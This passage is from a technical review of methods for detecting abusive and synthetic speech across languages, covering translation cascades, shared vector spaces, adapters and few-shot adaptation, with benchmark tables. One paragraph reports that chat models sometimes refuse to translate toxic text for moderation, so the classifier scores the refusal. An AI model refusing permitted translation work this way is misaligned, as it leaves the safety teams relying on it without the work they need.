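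Recognisers can also output text in the wrong alphabet, which makes the transcript useless to the text classifier. Keren and colleagues found that specifying the language and script largely solved this, so a cascade may need a reliable language identifier before the recogniser.

None of these averages gives s directly. Insults are often slang, and people tend to shout or mumble them, so they may appear correctly in automatic transcripts less often than ordinary words. A team can measure s by having native speakers transcribe a few hundred abusive clips and counting how many of the abusive phrases also appear in the automatic transcripts.

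### Translating before classifying

The best evidence on translation comes from written comments. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, collected ten toxicity datasets in 17 languages. For each language they compared the best combination of translation system and English-capable classifier with the best classifier that worked on the original text. They distinguished classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test comments from those trained on other data. The table gives the AUC for nine of the languages:

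| Language | No translation, trained on other data | Translated into English | No translation, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |

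Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. But in four of the 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both pipelines had AUCs below 0.5, worse than guessing. The comments in all four languages come from one dataset, whose Hindi comments also gave AUCs below 0.5. If that dataset's labels were reversed, for instance, the untranslated pipeline would be better in all four languages. Translation clearly helped in the other nine of the 13, with a median AUC gain of 0.10.

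The comparison favours translation a little, because the study used the test data to pick the best pipeline for each language, and many more of the candidates used translation. When both sides used the same multilingual classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. That classifier was trained on Jigsaw's English comments, and it was the best option without translation in 13 of the 16 languages. Most of the study therefore compares translation with applying an English-trained text classifier directly to other languages, which is the text equivalent of the zero-shot tests on speech.

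Labels from the same dataset remained valuable. Translation beat classifiers trained on such labels in only three of the seven languages that had them. One of the three was Amharic, where translation reached an AUC of 0.99. This is surprisingly high because Amharic has the least text online of the 17 languages, and the study found that translation generally helped more in languages with more text.

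General-purpose language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. The classifier then scores the polite refusal instead of the original abuse. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on translation lowered the refusal rate in all 17 languages and raised the AUC in 11, most of which have plenty of text online. A team that uses an ordinary chat model as a translator should at least detect refusals and process those clips another way.

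*Translate, then Detect* also asked Llama 3.1 to judge the comments itself. In six of the seven low-resource languages, this was less accurate than translating and then using a conventional classifier. The model had only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

Speech makes some of this harder, because a translator may drop a garbled word or replace it with a fluent, harmless guess, which hides the transcription error from anyone who reads only the English. In other ways speech is easier than written comments. For example, a good recogniser writes the standard spelling of whatever it hears, so speakers can't get a slur past a filter by misspelling it, as people who type can.

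### Comparing audio with transcripts

A transcript removes tone, so a classifier that uses the audio might make fewer mistakes. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox. It focused on false alarms on clips that mention a group of people, such as women or Muslims, because text classifiers often treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. Three annotators per language relabelled every clip, discussed their disagreements and corrected the transcripts, 21% of which contained errors.

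The researchers compared four detectors: a word list; Detoxify, a neural text classifier; the MuTox classifier with audio; and a version of MuTox trained on both speech and text but tested only on transcripts. The audio version had a lower false positive rate than the transcript-only version. When a clip mentioned a group, the audio version's rate fell, while the transcript-only version's rose. Correcting the transcripts made the text detectors slightly more accurate but barely changed their false positives on clips that mentioned groups. The researchers conclude that improving the classifier would reduce this bias more than improving the transcription, at least in English and Spanish.

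The advantage of audio is unclear. The version with audio had the lowest F1 of the four detectors. Its precision was higher than that of the version without audio, so its recall must have been lower, and a classifier that flags fewer clips will normally have fewer false alarms. A fair comparison would set both versions at the same recall. A stricter threshold wouldn't explain why the false positive rate was lower for clips that mentioned a group when the detector had audio, and higher when it didn't, but the study did no significance tests. Detoxify, which never had any audio, also had a low false positive rate that was lower still for clips that mentioned a group, so relying on a transcript doesn't make this bias inevitable.

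On 48 clips, the annotators couldn't agree or couldn't tell whether the speech was toxic. In one, they couldn't tell whether the speaker was joking when insulting people. The study counted any flag on these clips as a false alarm, and neither Detoxify nor MuTox with audio raised any. With so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Across the full set, annotators agreed unanimously on toxicity in only 66% of cases before discussion, so small differences between detectors may partly reflect which annotators' judgement became the label.

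### One vector space for speech and text

A vector space can make languages comparable without producing a transcript. SONAR, the encoder behind MuTox, is the main example. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, built it in two stages, beginning with text in 200 languages. An encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector, and a decoder has to produce the sentence's translation from that vector alone. If a French sentence and its Swahili translation have similar vectors, the decoder can turn both into the same English sentence, so the task encourages similar vectors but doesn't guarantee them. The full training loss adds two terms:

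L = L_translation + 0.1·L_distance + 0.01·L_denoising

The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Minimizing this term alone could give every sentence the same useless vector, but the translation task prevents that. The denoising term requires the decoder to restore a corrupted sentence in its original language.

In the experiments that led to this formula, the choice of task determined whether languages mixed or separated. Duquenne and colleagues gave each model a sentence in one of the 200 languages, searched for the nearest English vector, and counted how often that vector belonged to the wrong sentence. They also made the test harder by adding English near-duplicates with, for example, a changed name or number.

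| Training tasks | Wrong match | Wrong match among near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation, and copying the sentence | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation and distance | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| Translation, distance and a little denoising (SONAR) | 1.4% | 15.2% |

Copying a sentence requires a vector that records its language and wording, so the same sentence in two languages gets two different vectors. The final version matches sentences across languages slightly less well in exchange for vectors from which the decoder can recover more detail.

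The second stage adds speech. A speech encoder S receives a recording a, and the frozen text encoder T receives its transcript t. Training adjusts S to minimise

‖S(a) − T(t)‖²

The speech encoder is trained without translations. It matches English and Turkish speech to their own transcripts, which the text stage has already placed close together, so the speech ends up close together too.

A classification head can then work in languages for which it had no labels. Suppose the head is linear, with score w·v + b. If an English threat has vector v and the same threat in Turkish has vector v′, the two scores differ by w·(v′ − v), which is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the vectors. The closer the vectors, the less the score can change. If that distance is large compared with the distance between abusive and harmless English, this bound doesn't ensure that the head will classify the Turkish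 threat correctly.

Speech vectors are less precise than text vectors. Among near-duplicates, the wrong-match rate was 4.8% for French text and 12.3% for French speech. For Russian it was 6.5% and 24.6%, and for Swahili 7.1% and 22.8%. These errors matter for safety because a threat and a harmless remark can differ by only a name or a negation. However, the zero-shot classifier in the *MuTox* tests did about equally well on speech vectors and on transcripts.

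SONAR covered only 37 spoken languages and used separate encoders for different languages or language families, so an operator had to identify the language before choosing an encoder. Its successor needs only one encoder for 177 spoken languages. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, report that its smaller version picked the wrong match among near-duplicates 10.1% of the time on average across 36 spoken languages, compared with 17.7% for the original. They also trained a topic classifier on French text and ran it on text in 199 other languages. The classifier kept 99.4% of its French accuracy on average, compared with 92.3% with the original SONAR. Topics such as sport or politics mean much the same everywhere, so an abuse classifier would probably transfer less well. The test also didn't include speech.

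### How XLS-R and Whisper differ from SONAR

Developers often call all three encoders multilingual, but they learned different things:

| Encoder | Training task | Spoken languages | Direct pressure to align meanings across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Filling in masked audio | 128 | None |
| Meta's Omnilingual encoder | Filling in masked audio | Over 1,600 | None |
| Whisper | Transcription, and translation into English | 99 | Some, from translation |
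| SONAR | Matching the vectors of transcripts | 37 | Strong |
| Omnilingual SONAR | Matching the vectors of transcripts | 177 | Strong |

XLS-R was trained on audio alone, so it can represent the sounds of 128 languages well without placing a Turkish insult near its English translation. When a head trained on its English vectors is applied to another language, it has to rely on whatever the two languages share, such as shouting or similar words. Whisper's encoder has to support transcription in each language's own spelling, so its vectors probably retain information about which language is spoken. Whisper was also trained to translate into English, which should bring the vectors for some speech with the same meaning closer together, but nothing in its training compares the vectors of two languages.

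The encoder inside Meta's Omnilingual recognisers covers over 1,600 languages, by far the most in the table. It was trained on 4.3 million hours of audio and comes in sizes from 300 million to about 7 billion parameters. Janeiro and colleagues built Omnilingual SONAR by training this encoder further on 121,000 hours of transcribed speech. Omnilingual SONAR covers 177 languages, partly because they used only languages that the original 200-language text space already covered. When an encoder is said to "support" a language, developers should therefore check whether it was just trained on audio in that language or can also relate its sentences to those in other languages.

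SONAR's approach is wrong for detecting synthetic speech. A genuine recording and a perfect clone of the same sentence have the same transcript, so training pushes their vectors towards the same point and removes the difference that the detector needs. XLS-R keeps more of the signal, which helps explain why these detectors use it so often, but it still failed in HQ-MPSD despite being pretrained on 128 languages.

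### Aligning a classifier with text during training

A team can also add alignment to the training of its own classifier. At Roblox, Liu and colleagues paired a small Whisper encoder with Multilingual E5 Large, a text encoder that they kept frozen and used only during training. The classifier in use receives only audio. Its training loss combines two aims:

L = α·L_classifier + (1 − α)·L_text

The classifier term penalises wrong predictions for each category of abuse. The text term draws each clip's speech vector towards the vector of its transcript. One version uses squared distance, as SONAR does. The other is contrastive, which means that it also pushes the clip away from the transcripts of other clips. Let xᵢ be the vector of clip i, yᵢ the vector of its transcript, and sim the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Then

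L_text = −Σᵢ log [ exp(sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ]

where j runs over all transcripts in the training batch and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose that a batch has three transcripts, and a clip's similarity is 0.8 to its own and 0.1 and 0 to the others. With τ = 1, the fraction in brackets is 0.51 and the clip's loss is 0.67. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity or lowering the others.

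Liu and colleagues tested several settings on English voice chat. They measured average precision for four categories and took the mean:

| Training | Profanity | Racism | Bullying | Dating and sexting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier loss only | 93.80 | 66.26 | 37.15 | 35.39 | 58.15 |
| With squared distance, α = 0.1 | 94.73 | 73.65 | 40.67 | 37.19 | 61.56 |
| With contrastive loss, α = 0.1 | 95.35 | 77.25 | 40.84 | 37.90 | 62.84 |

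The best setting put 90% of the weight on matching text and 10% on detecting abuse. The text loss worked better on the encoder's last layer than on the first or middle layer, where the mean was about 60.

More than half of the total gain came from the racism category, where particular words often reveal the abuse. Detection of bullying and sexual advances improved by only 2.5 to 3.7 points and remained difficult. The extra loss may therefore have improved the encoder's recognition of words more than its understanding of sentences. The training labels also came from a text classifier run on automatic transcripts, so an encoder that represents transcripts well can learn them more easily. The gains are still real, because people labelled the test clips.

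The temperature τ, which Liu and colleagues left at 1 without tuning, may have limited the benefit. A low temperature makes the loss focus on the transcripts that are easiest to confuse with the right one. In experiments on text vectors, Janeiro and colleagues found that multiplying the similarities by 100, equivalent to τ = 0.01, reduced wrong matches among near-duplicates from 11.9% to 8.95%.

Liu and colleagues then trained one classifier on English, Spanish, French, German and Portuguese together. The contrastive loss improved results in almost all combinations of language and category, by 11% overall relative to the same classifier without it. The largest relative gain was 23%, for bullying in German, the language with the least training data. A multilingual text encoder places similar sentences from all five languages near one another, so abuse labelled in the other four languages may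 have improved the results in German.

All five languages had labels in training, so the experiment doesn't show that alignment helps in a language without labels. The team found in preliminary work that alignment needs both the speech encoder and the text encoder to have already been trained on the target languages, but they give no figures. This is plausible, because the speech encoder can only learn distinctions from the text loss that the text encoder already makes. If E5 gives two Welsh sentences nearly the same vector, matching those vectors will make the speech encoder worse at telling the sentences apart.

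### Removing language information with an adversary

Instead of pulling equivalent sentences together, a developer can train the encoder to hide which language it is processing. Adversarial training does this with a second head that tries to identify the language from the encoder's vectors. Let θ be the encoder's weights, φ those of the harm classifier and ψ those of the language classifier. Training seeks

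min over θ and φ, max over ψ, of L_harm(θ, φ) − λ·L_lang(θ, ψ)

The language classifier reduces its own loss, L_lang, while the encoder increases that loss and also helps the harm classifier. The constant λ sets how much the encoder gives up to hide the language. In practice, developers often use gradient reversal, in which the encoder's update subtracts the language gradient instead of adding it:

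θ ← θ − η·(∂L_harm/∂θ − λ·∂L_lang/∂θ)

Here η is the step size. Training the language classifier requires only the language of each clip, so a team can use unlabelled Turkish speech along with its labelled English clips.

Complete removal can force errors when abuse is more common in one language than in the other. Suppose that 10% of English clips and 2% of Turkish clips are abusive. If the vectors have the same distribution in both languages, any classifier using them will flag the same share of clips, q, in each. Its error rate is then at least |q − 0.10| in English and at least |q − 0.02| in Turkish, and these add up to at least 8 percentage points whatever the threshold. A classifier that flags nothing has error rates of 10% and 2%, which add up to 12 points. A team can avoid this problem by giving the adversary samples with equal shares of abuse, but the team then needs at least a rough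 idea of which Turkish clips are abusive.

Language information may remain even when the adversary can't identify the language, because the adversary may have been too weak or its training may not have kept up with the encoder's. To check, developers should freeze the encoder and train a new probe to identify the language. In the Parkinson's study by Kim and colleagues, for example, a probe could still identify the patients' language after centring.

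The evidence for removing language information is promising but indirect. Transfer improved in the two language-orthogonalization studies described earlier, on Parkinson's disease and synthetic speech, but neither study shows that an adversary is the best way to remove the information. It is not yet known whether adversarial training helps detect abusive speech in a new language.

Removing information about the language also doesn't ensure that sentences with the same meaning get similar representations. An encoder could meet the adversarial objective by keeping only loudness and pitch, which reveal little about the language and nothing about the words. SONAR's translation task avoids this because the decoder needs the sentence's content to translate it.

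### What a shared representation loses

Transcripts don't record tone of voice, and SONAR's training does little to make its speech encoder preserve it. Two recordings with the same transcript have the same target vector, whether the speaker is joking or furious. MuTox makes fewer false alarms with audio, but because its speech vectors come from SONAR, the benefit may have come from something other than tone. For example, less precise vectors may have made group names less conspicuous. The loss of tone may also partly explain why the SONAR-based classifier in *ToxicTone*, where sarcasm counts as toxic, missed half of the toxic clips even with Mandarin labels.

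A simple remedy is to give the classifier both the SONAR vector and a few acoustic measurements, such as loudness and speaking rate. Normal pitch and pace differ between languages, so adding these measurements brings back the problems described earlier. The team has to check that the measurements don't cause false alarms in the new language.

Translation can obscure a local slur even when every word is translated correctly. The Dutch insult *kankerlijer* literally means "cancer sufferer", so a word-for-word translation gives the English classifier a medical term. Translating it as "bastard" preserves the insult but understates it, because Dutch speakers consider swearing with diseases especially offensive. Models that map all languages into a shared vector space have the same problem, because they learn what phrases mean largely from translations. Keeping the original transcript alongside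 the translation lets a team search the transcript for local terms listed by native speakers, though the search will also match harmless uses.

Languages with little training data lose the most. In *Omnilingual ASR*, 95% of the languages with at least ten hours of transcribed speech had a character error rate below 10%, but only 36% of those with less did. In *Translate, then Detect*, the benefit of translation also grew with the amount of text available in a language. A cascade relies on both transcription and translation, so it may widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages even as its average accuracy rises.

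Data from related languages can partly make up for missing data. Janeiro and colleagues trained text encoders on progressively more languages and tested them on languages they had never seen. When the training set included relatives of the unseen languages, adding more languages cut the wrong-match rate by up to 20 percentage points, from about 60% to 40% for one group with very little data. The gain was only 2 to 5 points for unseen languages from different families. An encoder trained on Spanish and Italian but not Galician may therefore be useful in Galician, but Basque, which has no known relatives, would probably need its own training data.

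## Training separate or partly separate models for each language

If a shared representation works poorly in a language, as it might in Basque, a team can train part or all of the classifier for that language alone. The less of the classifier the languages share, the less training data from one helps with the others, so each language needs more labelled speech of its own. The system also has to identify a clip's language before it can select the right part or model.

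### From a separate threshold to a separate model

The language-specific part can be as small as a single number, the threshold, or as large as a complete model with its own encoder and head. A complete model can adapt fully to local sounds and standards, but total size and maintenance work grow with each language. Thirty copies of a detector built on the 300-million-weight version of XLS-R contain about nine billion weights, and the team has to retrain and retest all thirty after every policy change.

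A cheaper design keeps one encoder and gives each language its own head. A one-layer head on a vector of 1,024 numbers has just 1,025 weights. Separate heads can apply different standards to similar sounds, which helps with insults that only one culture recognises. They can't recover a distinction that the encoder has lost, such as the tones that separate *cāo* from *cào*. Developers can also let the heads share most of their weights. For a clip with vector x in language l, the score is then

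s = (w + δ_l)·x + b_l

where w is common to all languages and δ_l is the correction for one of them. Training adds a penalty proportional to ‖δ_l‖². A language with few labels therefore stays close to the shared head, while one with many can move away from it.

Adapters, small sets of extra weights inside a frozen model, change what the encoder extracts. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each large weight matrix W₀ stays fixed and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

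W = W₀ + B_l·A_l

If W₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it has 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, B_l is 1,024 by 8 and A_l is 8 by 1,024, so each language adds 16,384 weights, 1.6% as many as W₀ has.

A team can also briefly fine-tune the shared classifier on clips in the target language. This needs fewer labels than training from scratch, but it produces another full copy of the model, which may be worse at the languages the original handled.

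| Design | Labelled speech needed per language | Upkeep | Language identification | Mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model per language | Most | Retrain and test every model after each change | Essential | Weak unless the training clips are mixed too |
| Shared encoder, head per language | Moderate, or less if heads share weights | One encoder, many tiny heads | Chooses the head, though running every head is cheap | Several heads can score the clip, with more false alarms |
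| Adapter or prompt per language | Little to moderate | One frozen model, one small file per language | Chooses the file, unless the system falls back on shared parts | Depends on the fallback |
| Shared model tuned on the target | Little to moderate | Another full copy, and new tests in the old languages | Needed if several copies run side by side | May fail on the language it has partly forgotten |

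*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared shared and separate adapters for the speech recogniser MMS in 50 languages. One set of adapters for all 50 languages, with 3.2 million weights, gave a character error rate of 14.0%, compared with 16.8% for a separate set of 2.2 million weights for each language. The separate sets probably did worse because each learned from only one language's 20,000 clips.

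Separate sets are easier to maintain, because adding a language doesn't change the others. In the same study, tuning all the weights of another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, raised its character error rate on English, Spanish, French and German by 9.4 points, while tuning it with LoRA raised the rate by 4.3 points. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) used LoRA to limit this kind of damage when adapting recognisers to online Spanish lessons with 15.6 hours of speech, because they still had to recognise English. A safety team that tunes a shared model on Turkish should retest it on English.

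### Choosing a model for each clip

Suppose that a language identifier picks the right model for a share a of clips. If recall is r with the right model and r′ with the wrong one, overall recall is

R = a·r + (1 − a)·r′

Suppose, for example, that recall is 80% when the language identifier is right (r) and 40% when it is wrong (r′). Language-specific models then beat a shared model with 70% recall only if the identifier is right more than 75% of the time.

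Identifiers often do worse than that on people speaking a second language. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, tested a widely used identifier trained on 107 languages. It recognised German in 93.4% of clips with mainstream accents but only 61.3% of those with second-language accents. For French, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 80.1%. With the invented recall values above, the German figures would give recall of 77% for mainstream accents and 65% for second-language ones. The shared model would have lower recall than this for the first group and higher recall for the second.

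The identifier often labelled accented English as the speaker's native language. Labelling Dutch-accented English as Dutch accounted for 83% of the errors on that accent. Bafna and Wiesner also cut recordings into half-second pieces and reversed the order of the pieces, which hardly affected the accuracy of two common identifiers. These models evidently rely on individual sounds more than on words. Adding a component that uses the sequence of phones raised accuracy on second-language English accents from 57% to 82% in one collection and from 56% to 64% in another, but lowered accuracy by about three points on a standard test of 102 languages.

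When the language identifier has low confidence, the system can send the clip to the shared classifier. It can also mix shared and language-specific components, as in the recogniser described in *Zipper-LoRA* (2026), where a router sets the mix using information about the language. *Efficient Multilingual ASR Finetuning via LoRA Language Experts* (2025) trains one LoRA set per language in advance, then merges them or uses them to teach a single multilingual model, which removes the separate identification step. For synthetic speech, the router in *Mixture of Low-Rank Adapter Experts in Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) needs no language label. It chooses among small LoRA experts according to the features of the clip, so different experts can specialise in different traces of synthesis.

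When a speaker switches languages within a clip, no single language label is correct. An operator could run the models for both languages and flag the clip if either score is high enough, but if each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips, together they may flag up to 2%. Thirty such models with independent errors would wrongly flag 26%. The operator could instead detect the switch first. *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026) uses a few recordings in each language to find the parts of an encoder's vectors that differ between the two, then tracks those parts through an utterance. A safety system could use such a method to send mixed clips to a shared classifier.

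Few safety datasets can test this. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) introduced Arabic–English video fakes that switch language within sentences, because existing detectors mostly dealt with one language at a time. For *VietPrism*, Hoang and Le (2026) collected 993 hours of genuine Vietnamese speech from online videos, almost half of it containing some English, and cloned the speakers with four synthesisers. They tested five detectors that had all seen Vietnamese in training. For fakes from MiniMax, the only commercial synthesiser, switching into English raised the EER by up to 7.1 points. Fakes from the open-source synthesisers didn't show this pattern. The mixed clips contained fewer than three English words on average, so the result is weak evidence about speakers who alternate whole sentences.

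Even a Vietnamese model would have to cover several dialects. One detector in the study had an EER of 17% on southern speech and 29% on southwestern speech, averaged over the synthesisers. Another detector's EER was between 13% and 14% in all five dialect groups. Hoang and Le caution that recording conditions and the mix of speakers may explain some of the differences.

### Adapting an English-trained detector to eight languages

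*Are audio DeepFake detection models polyglots?* (Marek, Kawa and Syga, 2025) compares several ways of adapting a synthetic speech detector, using speech in English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian. The genuine speech came from audiobooks and most of the fakes from version 3 of MLAAD.

The team used different synthesisers for tuning and testing, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising familiar software. It tuned detectors on fakes from VITS and Griffin-Lim and tested them on fakes from two versions of XTTS, then swapped the two groups and averaged the EERs. XTTS didn't support Ukrainian, so the team used two other synthesisers for that language.

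The starting detector was trained on all of ASVspoof 2019, which has more than 120,000 English clips. Each language-specific training set had only about 4,000 clips, according to Marek and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The table gives EERs for the best of five designs, XLS-R followed by AASIST. The last column averages seven runs, each leaving out a different one of the other languages.

| Test language | English training only | Small target-language set only | English, then the target | English, then the seven others | English, then seven including the target |
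|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.81% | 13.35% | 1.65% | 3.61% | 1.47% |
| English | 1.57% | 16.59% | 0.63% | 1.94% | 0.58% |
| Spanish | 2.48% | 29.10% | 1.10% | 2.60% | 1.22% |
| French | 0.38% | 11.28% | 0.11% | 0.47% | 0.10% |
| Italian | 0.31% | 25.70% | 0.22% | 0.66% | 0.34% |
| Polish | 0.36% | 6.79% | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Russian | 15.74% | 12.27% | 3.59% | 22.62% | 10.27% |
| Ukrainian | 0.60% | 23.26% | 0.42% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

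Tuning on the target language lowered the error in all eight languages. Tuning on the other seven languages instead used roughly seven times as many clips but raised the error in six languages. Ukrainian was a clear exception and Polish a marginal one. The Ukrainian fakes were probably easy to detect anyway, because automatic transcripts of them contained far more errors than transcripts of fakes in the other languages.

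Training only on the small target-language set gave much worse results than training on English in every language except Russian. The gap was narrower for AASIST with hand-designed features, a smaller detector that has no pretrained encoder and had less to learn. In Spanish and Italian, training it only on the target language worked slightly better than training it on English. With a few thousand clips, a full model per language therefore makes little sense unless it starts from a detector already trained for the task on other data.

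It is less clear whether to tune on one language or on several that include it. Excluding Russian, the average error is 0.62% with single-language tuning and 0.56% with multilingual tuning, which is practically a tie. On those results, the team could maintain one multilingual detector instead of seven separate ones. In Russian, however, the multilingual detector had almost three times the error of the single-language one.

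Russian may have been hard because of the synthesisers used to make the fake clips. In the multilingual runs, the standard deviation of the Russian EER was about as large as the EER itself, so the detector must have been nearly perfect on one group of synthesisers and wrong on about a fifth of clips from the other. XLS-R was pretrained on only 166 hours of Russian, compared with over 20,000 hours of Polish, but that can't be the main reason Russian was hard. The pretraining included even less Ukrainian, and two detectors without a pretrained encoder also had EERs of 18% and 23% on Russian.

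Tuning on Ukrainian, the closest relative of Russian in the set, didn't help with Russian either. It left the Russian EER at 18.1%, worse than with no tuning. Tuning on any one of the seven non-English languages also raised the detector's English EER from 1.6% to between 2.5% and 4.8%.

The benefit of target-language data depends on the detector. Tuning MesoNet, a small detector, on the target language raised its error in seven of the eight languages. Two other detectors, including one built on Whisper, had equal error rates above 30% in every language before tuning and mostly stayed above 30% afterwards.

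Some of the gain from target-language clips may also have come from the detector learning to recognise particular voices and microphones during tuning. The study separated the synthesisers but doesn't describe separating the audiobook narrators. A repeat of the study could use a much wider range of fakes. *MLAAD* grew from 54 synthesisers and 23 languages in version 3 (2024) to 140 synthesisers and 51 languages in the version released in January 2026.

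Hoang and Le's results show that training on the target language gives little protection against unfamiliar synthesisers. One of their detectors, whose training data included Vietnamese, had an EER of 0% on two synthesisers and 56% on a third. Another detector had an EER of almost 100% on one synthesiser, meaning it scored nearly all of those fakes as more likely to be genuine than the real recordings.

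### Adapting with ten or a hundred clips

With only a handful of labelled clips, fine-tuning tends to memorise them. A prototypical network leaves the weights alone. It averages the vectors of the labelled fakes into one prototype and the vectors of the genuine clips into another, then compares a new clip with both. If the distances are d_fake and d_real,

P(fake) = exp(−d_fake) / [exp(−d_fake) + exp(−d_real)]

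A clip at distance 1 from the fake prototype and 2 from the genuine one has a 73% probability of being fake. Developers train the network on many small practice tasks, each with a few labelled clips and a few to classify, so that its vectors suit this method.

Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing*, trained such a network on ASVspoof 2019, with a frozen multilingual encoder. Their version replaces the plain average with a weighted one, so that more informative clips count for more. They compared it with fine-tuning an ordinary detector on the same number of clips:

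| Adaptation | Japanese EER | Mandarin EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| Prototypes, 10 clips per class | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 clips per class | 26.6% | 41.5% |
| Prototypes, 100 clips per class | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 100 clips per class | 4.3% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning on 10 clips per class made the detector worse. With 100 clips per class, fine-tuning was by far the best option, while the prototypes had hardly improved. A team that can label 200 clips in a language should therefore probably fine-tune.

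Fine-tuning on the clips adapted the detector to more than a new language. Before fine-tuning, it had EERs of 32% to 39% on four English sets from the same benchmark, higher than on Japanese or Mandarin. Fine-tuning on 100 clips per class cut the error on English audiobooks from 34.6% to 17.6%. Much of the benefit in Japanese may likewise have come from adapting to the new recordings and synthesisers.

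For abusive speech, Sankaran and colleagues used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a few examples can quickly adapt. They applied it to the ADIMA recordings in ten Indian languages. The method works as follows:

1. Pass each clip through a frozen encoder and reduce the result to one vector. The team compared Whisper with CLSRIL-23, and plain averaging over time with scaling each moment's vector to length 1 before averaging.
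2. Draw k labelled clips from each language, half of them abusive. With k = 50, this gives 500 clips in total.
3. Starting from common weights θ, take a small training step on the clips from each language l, which gives adapted weights θ_l = θ − α∇L_l(θ).
4. Measure how well each θ_l classifies further clips from its language, and adjust the common starting point so that the adapted versions do better: θ ← θ − β∇Σ_l L_l(θ_l).
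5. Repeat, then test the network on held-out clips in each language.

Here L_l is the classification loss in language l, and α and β are step sizes. The trained network is small, with two hidden layers.

With Whisper, scaled vectors and k = 100, accuracy ranged from 77.8% in Kannada to 85.2% in Malayalam. More labels made no consistent difference to accuracy, which averaged 81.3% across the ten languages with 50 clips per language and 81.4% with 200. The method for computing the vectors mattered far more, since plain averaging gave only 72.3% with 50 clips. CLSRIL-23 reached about 73% with scaled vectors, even though it was pretrained on Indian languages.

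These results don't show how well the method would work in an eleventh language, because training included all ten. Sankaran and colleagues also didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same 500 clips, so the good scores may come more from Whisper's vectors than from meta-learning. The results do suggest that 50 labelled clips per language can be enough when the encoder is good, the languages are pooled and the abuse is mostly loud profanity.

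### Splitting a prompt into shared and language-specific parts

In *Speak No Evil, Just Prompt*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested partial separation on many more languages. Their dataset, PolySpeechTox, has 11,235 clips in 44 languages, or 53 languages and accents when six varieties of Arabic, three of Chinese and three of English are counted separately. About 55% of the clips are labeled toxic, for offensive words or for a sarcastic, contemptuous or threatening tone.

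The speech came from social media and online communities. To add rarer kinds of abuse, the team used text-to-speech software to read written comments aloud, and kept a synthetic clip only if three listeners thought it was a real person speaking. Three annotators then labelled every clip, and the team discarded any clip the annotators disagreed on. A second group of three checked 40% of the dataset.

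The classifier, SoftPrompt-TSD, uses MiMo-Audio-7B, a language model that accepts sound as well as text. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the audio and the written instruction. For language l, the prompt is

P_l = [P_task ; P_shared + Δ_l]

P_task is meant to capture the task, and P_shared the patterns that languages have in common. Both are the same for every language. Δ_l belongs to one language or accent, and a penalty keeps it small, as with the correction δ_l in the tied heads. If the language is unknown, the system leaves out Δ_l. The classifier compares the model's scores for the words "toxic" and "safe".

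The ablation, in which the team trained versions with some parts missing, gives these AUCs on all test clips together, in per cent:

| Trained parts of the prompt | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 55.49 |
| Task | 94.07 |
| Shared | 94.61 |
| Language-specific | 96.49 |
| Task and shared | 95.58 |
| Task and language-specific | 96.95 |
| Shared and language-specific | 97.59 |
| All three | 98.07 |

Training any prompt at all produced most of the improvement. Adding the language-specific part to the other two raised the AUC from 95.58 to 98.07, which removed more than half of the remaining ranking errors. The language-specific part alone did better than the two common parts together, even though each language had only about 130 training clips. In the speech recognition study, separate adapters did worse than shared ones. The difference may be because a classifier has much less to learn than a recogniser,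 but a separate prompt could also pick up quirks in how the team collected clips for each language.

LoRA on the same frozen model reached 94.04, close to the versions with a single shared prompt. The LoRA weights were probably the same for all languages. If so, SoftPrompt-TSD's lead may come more from using language information than from using prompts.

The team also tested four cascades that began with Whisper transcripts. Two used existing text classifiers and reached AUCs of 85.23 and 77.59, counting only the languages that each classifier supports. The other two used a 7-billion-parameter text model adapted to the task, which reached 85.56 with LoRA and 86.54 with a trained prompt. None of the cascades had access to tone, which the annotators had counted as evidence, and all of them relied on a recogniser that is weak in many of the languages.

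For languages absent from training, Zuo and colleagues trained on the better-resourced languages and tested on 17 low-resource ones. SoftPrompt-TSD stayed ahead of the three earlier audio classifiers they retrained for comparison, including MuTox. They also held out one accent at a time:

| Held-out accent | SoftPrompt-TSD | Best earlier audio classifier | SoftPrompt-TSD with that accent in training |
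|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese Chinese | 81.00 | 75.36 | 90.80 |
| Nigerian English | 74.37 | 69.06 | 100.00 |
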